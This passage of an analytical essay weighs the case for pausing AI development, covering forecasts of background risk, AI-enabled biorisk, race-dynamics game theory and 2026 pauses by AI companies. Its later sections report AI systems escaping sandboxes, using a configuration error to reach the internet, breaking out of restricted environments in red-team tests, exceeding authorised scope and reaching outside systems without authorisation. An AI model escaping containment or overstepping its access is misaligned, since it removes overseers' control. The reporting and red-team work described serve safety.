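Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within one to six months. To reward careful answers to longer-term questions, the tournament paid participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates, which might mean they were better informed. Hadshar's alternative explanation is that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

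Only 14 biorisk experts entered the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and seven completed the final survey. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that such a survey should hardly influence anyone's views. That is a reasonable objection to treating the experts' 1.01% as the view of biologists, but it gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.012%.

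The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the forecaster's expertise does. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave answers six orders of magnitude lower when asked for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage. An employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that.

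Forecasters can also disagree widely about nearer and more concrete questions. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who in March 2022 estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. Their highest estimate was 0.02%, and their lowest was about four million times smaller.

The surveys show fairly well how forecasters' beliefs about different risks are related. Tournament participants who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, and few changed their minds after months of paid debate. This limits how freely anyone can combine their estimates. A case for a long pause that takes transition risk from the pessimists and background risk from the optimists combines estimates that few of the forecasters held together.

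The median participant in the 2024 nuclear survey thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and the experts gave the invasion a 25% chance by 2030. Assuming a constant yearly risk therefore hides how much the danger of a ten-year delay in AI depends on its timing, since the delay might fall in a quiet decade or in one with most of the century's risk.

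The tournament's questions for 2030 should help show whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to longer-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists nuclear use and public health emergencies among the outcomes the institute will track. Even perfect scores on these outcomes would leave extinction forecasts largely untested.

### How much superintelligence would remove

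None of these surveys asked how much of the background risk a safe superintelligence would remove. Bostrom suggests that such a system could counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid war and advise them on the consequences of major decisions. Countering bioweapons is mostly a technical problem, but the other two also require leaders with nuclear weapons to accept the system's advice.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence removed all the pandemic risk and half the nuclear risk. That would eliminate about four-fifths of the combined extinction risk on the tournament experts' figures, but less than three-fifths on the superforecasters', which contain relatively more nuclear risk. Only the risk that superintelligence would remove counts against waiting, so the combined figure overstates the danger of a pause, especially if nuclear war is the main threat and superintelligence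 cannot prevent it.

The surveys might also understate the danger of a pause. The tournament asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so a participant who expected superintelligence in 2050 to make the world safer would have given a lower figure for 2100. The rate of catastrophe during a long pause would then be higher than the forecast implies. There is little sign of this in the nuclear figures. Williams and colleagues calculate that the tournament experts' yearly rate for nuclear catastrophe was 0.11% to 2030, 0.12% to 2050 and 0.11% to 2100. Either the experts did not expect AI to change the danger much, or they hardly considered its effect.

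### The threat from AI already released

A pause would not withdraw the AI that people can already use, so it might leave the world facing a new threat without the more advanced AI that could defend against it.

Most of the evidence concerns biological weapons. In December 2024 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the large language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 leading forecasters about more capable models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic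 rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Success on a written test may not carry over to the laboratory, however. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial, found no substantial gain in novices' ability to complete complex procedures. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters had expected much better results, with a median forecast of 27% on a measure that came out at 5%. Most then lowered their forecasts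 of a large outbreak in 2028, but only slightly.

They also said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. The experts of 2025 had predicted a larger increase from a good score on a written test. The groups and starting points may have differed, but it is odd for direct evidence of laboratory success to raise the estimate by less than a test score does. The 1.5% therefore looks too high for mid-2025 models. The trial cannot show how much help the stronger models released since then would give.

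Even if the 1.5% were right, it covers epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and almost all of those would leave humanity's prospects intact. The extra 1.2 percentage points would double Carlsmith's background risk only if about one in twelve of the additional epidemics ended in existential catastrophe, which seems far too many.

The effect on ordinary mortality is also small. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a case in which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which means about 10,000 expected deaths a year, compared with about 60 million from all causes. These estimates are highly uncertain, and they would be higher if AI could also help discover new viruses. That possibility is more worrying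 for civilisation, because influenza is unlikely to cause extinction.

Besides pathogens, Bostrom mentions swarms of autonomous drones, damage to political processes, and a rise in geopolitical stakes that sets off a major war. The surveys give no separate probabilities for these.

A pause would also prevent some harm, because new models would help attackers too, at least until better defences arrived. The risk fairly attributed to a pause is therefore the risk from existing AI during the extra years, minus the risk newer models would have added in that time. The newest survey comes closer to measuring this difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Many of the questions specified a pace of AI progress, so that the Institute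 could estimate how much of the risk comes from rapid advances in the near term, which is the only part a pause could avoid.

### Lowering the risk while waiting

Background risk may change during a pause. Experts in the 2025 survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' internal parameters private and blocked tricks for evading safeguards, and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

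Some of these measures do not work on AI models that are already public. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it cannot take back the copies or stop others from removing the safeguards. DNA screening still helps, because an attacker with an unrestricted model may still need to order DNA. None of these measures requires superintelligence, and better vaccines and disease surveillance would also protect against natural pandemics, which the superforecasters considered slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity.

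Nuclear risk is harder to reduce. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that six policies together would halve the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster expected a 42% reduction. The six were:

- a secure crisis communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states;
- reviews by those states of how accidental or inadvertent use could happen;
- ratification of the nuclear test ban by all of them;
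- a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons;
- an end to the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike;
- a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems, together with a shared method for assessing it.

The last of these is a restraint on AI. If similar measures halved civilisation's background risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the best wait in the constructed example would lengthen from 23 years to about 30. But the experts gave even the communications network, one of their two favourites, only a 15% chance of adoption. They thought it would cut the risk by 25% if adopted, so the expected reduction was about 4%. They estimated that $500 million of campaign funding would raise the chance of adoption to 25%, and the expected reduction to about 6%.

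## Game theory of a careful developer falling behind

Background risk aside, a developer that holds back alone may let a less careful rival launch first. Whether it should still hold back depends on how the rival behaves with and without competition, which several game-theoretic models address.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work builds on a short model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and five quantities describe the race:

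- n is the number of teams;
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ;
- μ is the importance of capability, and when it is low, a team gains more ground by cutting corners than by being good;
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution);
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

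A team with capability c and a level of precautions s scores c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and from then on only its precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other side, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. Gain and loss balance when se/μ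 = 1/n, so

s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as capability becomes more important.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
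|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, and so does a strong team that knows a rival is close behind. However, the risk can be lower when teams know each other's capability than when they know only their own. With μ = 1, two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second. Adding teams can even lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

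The model shows how racing erodes safety, but it gives a careful team little reason to stay in the race. If one of two teams leaves, the other takes every precaution, because precautions only slow it down and it no longer has anyone to beat. With full enmity and no information, reducing the number of teams from five to four lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. The usual fear about unilateral restraint therefore depends on a possibility the model leaves out, that a rival would be careless even without competition. Such a rival might underestimate the danger or be bad at safety work.

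### Burning a lead

When every team's capability is public, the top team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 lets the leader take 30% of full precautions. If the leader took more, it would be worthwhile for the second team to cut corners and overtake it.

Carlsmith calls using up an advantage in this way "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", which means slowing or stopping even though others will overtake. A developer that burns a lead still has a good chance of building the decisive system itself, while one that drops out can take as long as it likes but its precautions no longer determine what happens.

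Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the strong assumption that the best team always wins and let luck play a part. They call a race decisive if small advantages in performance produce large differences in the chance of winning, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are made public, rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals that learn they are close abandon safety to get ahead. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both sides ran hazardous tests along the way. A careful developer that trails the field but keeps running such tests is therefore still a source of risk.

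A shrinking lead can sometimes reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If hostility is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the state is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So a careful leader that lets a very hostile and capable rival catch up may make both of them safer, whereas letting a weak or only moderately hostile rival catch up adds a second state using the risky technology.

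There is a little experimental evidence on the temptation to take risks when behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players representing AI companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always earns more points in that round (2.4 against 1 if the other player is safe, and 2 against 0.6 if not), but it adds to the player's risk of losing everything at the end. If both players are safe throughout, each can expect 59 points. If both are always unsafe, each can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk, so mutual safety has the higher expected score once p exceeds about 13%. As the title says, falling behind drove players towards the unsafe option. But *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests AI language models in a race with similar two-player rules, states that a failure wipes out only the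 failing company's points. Such a game can show how people react to falling behind, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if failure also killed their rivals.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Many arguments for racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this picture to supporters of racing and rejects it, partly by arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The main alternative is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

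Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise you set the terms of the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival sets the terms. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is only 10%, and the world order falls somewhere between the two. Rushing is therefore better on both counts if the rival is certain to rush. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which a better position may well not justify.

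How much is too much depends on how bad the rival's world order would be. Carlsmith puts no numbers on that, so the following values are constructed. Count extinction as 0, survival on your own terms as 1 and survival on the rival's terms as v, with the in-between order worth (1 + v)/2. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. These are your expected values:

| Your choice | Rival holds back, v = 0.5 | Rival rushes, v = 0.5 | Rival holds back, v = 0 | Rival rushes, v = 0 |
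|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With v = 0.5, you do best by matching the rival, as in a stag hunt. With v = 0, when living under the rival is no better to you than extinction, rushing is better whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is v = 1/9, where 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 equals 0.5. So restraint is stable for you unless you think life under the rival's order is worth less than a ninth of life under your own. If mutual restraint lowered the risk only to 40%, v would have to be above two-thirds for restraint to be stable.

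The safer country is more tempted to break mutual restraint. A rival that accepted these figures would get only 0.40 by rushing alone, because it would face a 60% risk of extinction. Mutual restraint would give it at least 0.45, even if the two countries hate each other's order equally.

The stability of mutual restraint helps little if neither side trusts the other. With v = 0.5, holding back is your better choice only if you think the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith points out that these expectations can be self-fulfilling, since a country that assumes its opponent will defect gives the opponent a reason to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some earlier authors had already called the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

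*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model. In this model, a catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser equally, so the prospect of one doesn't affect when each side chooses to launch, and only the fear of coming second does. This reasoning is sound if somebody is bound to launch and the danger is the same whoever does, but it fails if both sides can wait and the danger falls while they do, as in Carlsmith's example.

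Carlsmith's own caveat, that one side may not believe in the danger at all, is more worrying. Suppose the rival thinks its launch would carry a 5% risk. Even if it thought mutual restraint would remove the risk entirely, it would rather rush unless v were above 0.9. Below that value, it would rush whatever you did and decline a mutual slowdown, so the situation is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Promises of good behaviour would not change its mind, although evidence about the danger might.

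### Restraint between rivals that can react

In these examples each side chooses once, but real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that set their speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time.

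In "racing", both firms always go at full speed. In "pacing", firms that are level advance together along the safety threshold, but if one is ahead, it runs to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while the firm behind races. The leader in a pacing equilibrium therefore lets its lead shrink purely out of self-interest.

Starting level at the threshold, the firms jointly prefer pacing to racing when the effective hazard, roughly the yearly chance of disaster from racing, exceeds

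(1 − g)(α − β).

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at full speed. In a hypothetical case where profits would grow by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances at half of top development speed, pacing is better for both firms once the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

Even though both firms prefer pacing, they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can persist, so two firms could race towards a disaster that both would have avoided if they had expected each other to hold back. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as development. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it reduces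 their profit. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only after a delay, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information mostly raises the danger, but they model a single contest, in which a team that knows how close its rival is can judge how much it would gain by cutting corners. In a continuing contest, a firm can also use information to respond when its rival cheats. A developer whose restraint depends on its rival's restraint therefore has good reason to want openness about internal models, even if that reveals how narrow its lead is.

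A leader may also be able to persuade a laggard to hold back by offering something in return. GovAI's *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions, each side is better off keeping to the pact, so it needs no outside enforcement.

### When leaving the race raises the risk

Now suppose that the rival will not hold back. A careful developer has to decide whether to stay in the race or leave. Let q be its chance of winning if it stays. Let C be the risk of catastrophe if it wins and R the risk if the rival wins, both under racing pressure. Let U be the risk if the rival builds the system unopposed. Leaving gives a risk of U, so staying is safer only if

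U > qC + (1 − q)R.

Rearranging shows what the developer has to weigh:

R − U < (U − C) × q / (1 − q).

The left-hand side is how much competition reduces the rival's safety. The right-hand side is the careful developer's safety advantage over an unopposed rival, multiplied by its chance of winning.

The numbers in the table are again invented. The careful developer's risk is 50% and the unopposed rival's is 60%, so if the careful developer leaves, the risk is always 60%.

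| Careful developer's chance of winning | Staying, if competition lifts the rival's risk to 65% | Staying, if competition lifts it to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 53% | 55% |

With even odds of winning, staying in the race is safer in one case and more dangerous in the other, and staying and leaving are equally risky when the rival's risk is 70%. The developer's odds matter just as much. A developer with a 20% chance of winning does more harm than good by staying if its presence raises the rival's risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. So a developer that has fallen far behind has a weak safety case for continuing, unless it can influence the leader in some other way.

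C must be the careful developer's risk in a race, which may be much higher than its risk at a pace it chose itself. If competition raised C to 60%, staying in the race could never be the safer choice in this example. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, U is zero, so staying cannot help there either.

Slowing down to use a lead for safety is often better than either racing at full speed or leaving the race. Suppose the careful developer slows down enough to cut its own risk of catastrophe from 50% to 40% and still has even odds of winning. If the rival's risk is 65%, the total risk falls to 52.5%. But if the developer slows down for so long that its chance of winning drops to 20%, the total risk is 60%, the same as if it had left the race.

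Carlsmith notes that a developer that has dropped out can put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away. If that lowered the risk from the unopposed rival from 60% to 55%, leaving would be safer than staying, which carries a 57.5% risk. But Stafford and colleagues caution that when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can encourage their use, and this "risk compensation" weakens the benefit or even reverses it.

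The case for staying is stronger in a crowded race. One departure hardly changes the pressure on everyone else, so U and R are nearly equal, and staying is safer whenever the developer is more careful than the others. For example, in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with full enmity, no information and μ = 2, going from ten teams to nine lowers the risk only from 80% to 78%.

### A mistake for one and the right policy for all

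If the risk of extinction is 57.5% when a developer stays in the race and 60% when it leaves, then judged by that risk alone, a developer that leaves is overcautious, because it raises the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the rival also stopped, and the risk fell to the 10% in Carlsmith's example, leaving would be part of the best policy available. The two cases differ only in whether the rival stops, so critics can be right that a lone pause is dangerous while advocates are right that a joint one is badly needed.

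The 2.5-point margin is also thin. Suppose the rival would certainly have carried on if the developer stayed, but had a 5% chance of following it out of the race if it left. The expected risk would then be 57.5% either way, and any chance above 5% would make leaving the safer choice. The result is just as sensitive in the other direction, since leaving would be riskier if a developer outside the race lost its say in any later agreement.

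Nobody has measured q, C, R or U for any real pair of developers, so the models can show which facts matter but cannot settle whether a particular company should stay in the race or leave. They treat each company or state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out disagreements among boards, investors and staff. Most also end with one winner and one decisive launch, although several developers might reach dangerous capabilities within months of each other.

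Even honest developers could misapply the rule, since each may think it is the careful one. Suppose two identical companies would each run a 65% risk in a race and a 60% risk alone, but each wrongly believes that its own risk in a race is only 50%. Each calculates that the overall risk is 57.5% if it stays, the average of its own 50% and its rival's 65%, and 60% if it leaves. Both therefore stay for the sake of safety. The true risk is then 65%, and either company could have lowered it to 60% by leaving.

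## What happened when AI companies held back

In 2026 several leading AI companies stopped or slowed part of their work while their rivals carried on. Each episode is a small test of whether a company that holds back alone will lose the lead to a less careful one. The companies feared this, and that fear had already influenced their safety rules.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.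 The company now relies on published safety roadmaps, risk reports and some outside review. In announcing the change, Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

Its reason for dropping the pledge is the classic argument against unilateral restraint: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer contribute to safety research. PC Gamer quotes this passage from the policy, along with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

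This argument is stronger against promising to stop indefinitely than against giving up some of a lead. Anthropic seems to have given up part of its own lead by holding back its Mythos model, which it began doing in the same month that it dropped the pledge. But a public promise has an advantage over case-by-case decisions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may race only because each expects the other to, and a credible promise could change that expectation.

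OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a clause about competitors since April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It says that it would first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
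- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." That leaves out the conditions, which make the clause much narrower. But the third condition is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could truthfully say that a similar release of its own would add little to the total risk. The fourth condition limits how far OpenAI could then relax its safeguards, but the limit would depend on how careless the rival had been.

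### The pauses and delays of 2026

Four episodes have reasonably clear dates.

| Company | Length | What it held back | Cost, in the company's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | About four months | Its Mythos model | "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks or more | Some training of its most advanced models | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models | "a real competitive cost" |
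| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | The initial training of its next model | "very substantial" |

The Mythos delay is the longest, and the only one for which the company estimated how much of its lead it lost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, posted the estimate on X in October, months afterwards. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes him.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety. By OpenAI's account, the two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models intended for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. According to Business Today's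 *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint".

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web servers use, so the search also helped people outside the company.

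Eleven days was therefore long enough to make OpenAI's systems measurably harder to escape from. It is much less clear whether that time helped with alignment. Engineers can find and patch a software flaw in days, but nobody expects to learn how to align a superintelligence that quickly. The timing models discussed earlier assume that waiting lowers transition risk, but better containment lowers that risk only if it still holds against far more capable systems.

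Three other measures are harder to compare. According to press reports in late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, and Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Delaying a release mainly reduces a company's sales. Its staff can often keep using the model to develop the next one, so the delay may do little to slow the company's progress towards superintelligence, and therefore little to help a rival get there first.

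Anthropic's latest delay affects progress more directly. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called on the industry to slow its capability gains. On 30 November he announced that pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training a model, would start in January instead of November. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) against theft and to improve the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

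Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay. The company has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

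Anthropic has adopted a further small restraint. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when it meant to start pretraining, as the blog Tech Trenches points out. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and when that work is good enough. The best evidence that the delay is real is the company's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even the blog's author believes that Anthropic delayed something.

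### What holding back cost

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rivals kept going, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. OpenAI's 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of the same lead. These are upper limits because they assume the company makes no progress during the delay.

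So far, the delay also looks small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. At the company's invitation, the nonprofit METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Even if Anthropic lost six full weeks of a year at the new speed, it would still make nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

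Companies have reasons to make their sacrifices sound large, so other people's behaviour is useful evidence. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, yet its share sale raised a record $81 billion. The sale is better evidence than the later share price, since buyers could read about the delay beforehand. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after trading began, but that rise proves little because Anthropic was joining MSCI's global indexes and index funds had to buy its shares.

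OpenAI has been less specific. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shifting attention to safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman describe the September pause as a competitive setback but don't estimate its size in money or months.

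OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Demand for Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Any chips the pause freed could have served paying customers, so the net cost of the pause may have been lower than in a month with less demand.

A company that holds back may also lose staff. 80,000 Hours argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and the best researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that restraint can instead help recruitment, and that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the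 practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates cite such practices to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Neither side gives figures on how many researchers a pause has attracted or driven away.

### Whether rivals gained or followed

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began and ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. It released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, around the time its own delay began. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

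None of this shows that a pause helped a rival. A company that launches a model two days into a competitor's pause has been working on it for much longer. Google must likewise have trained its autumn models largely before Anthropic's delay began. Anthropic's late start to pretraining will affect its position only when the resulting model would have been ready, some time in 2027. If Anthropic falls behind then, it will still be hard to tell whether the delay was responsible, because leads of a few months can appear and disappear for many other reasons.

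A good test of how pausing affects a company would compare companies that paused with similar ones that did not. There are too few leading developers to do this, and they chose when to pause, often after something had gone wrong. A company that falls behind after an incident might have done so anyway, for instance because it had to rebuild its systems. If a company keeps its lead, it may have paused only because it was far enough ahead to do so without being overtaken.

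The evidence on whether restraint spreads is a little better. Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting in September, but the companies then acted separately. OpenAI's September pause ended a month or more before Anthropic's delay began, and Google kept releasing models through the autumn. Anthropic's unilateral promise in September to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access like an employee's, spread further. Such a promise is much easier to match than a delay in training. Altman said OpenAI would match it, and a voluntary accord between the White House and leading companies later recommended similar steps.

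OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Altman and Brockman hope this practice will become part of a shared standard, under which developers could pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. If rivals also published their figures, each company could more easily see whether the others were racing ahead.

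In early December 2026, OpenAI is training its most advanced models again and Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January. Both companies want common rules but not a general halt. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build it first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international agreement. A few weeks' delay at one company can't show what a delay of several years would do.

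### Whether the company holding back is the more careful one

Even a pause that clearly made a company lose its lead would be dangerous only if the new leader were less careful. Anthropic's policy is based on the assumption that the developer that pauses is the responsible one. That assumption is doubtful because, in 2026, agents from several leading companies, including some that had held back, reached outside systems without authorisation.

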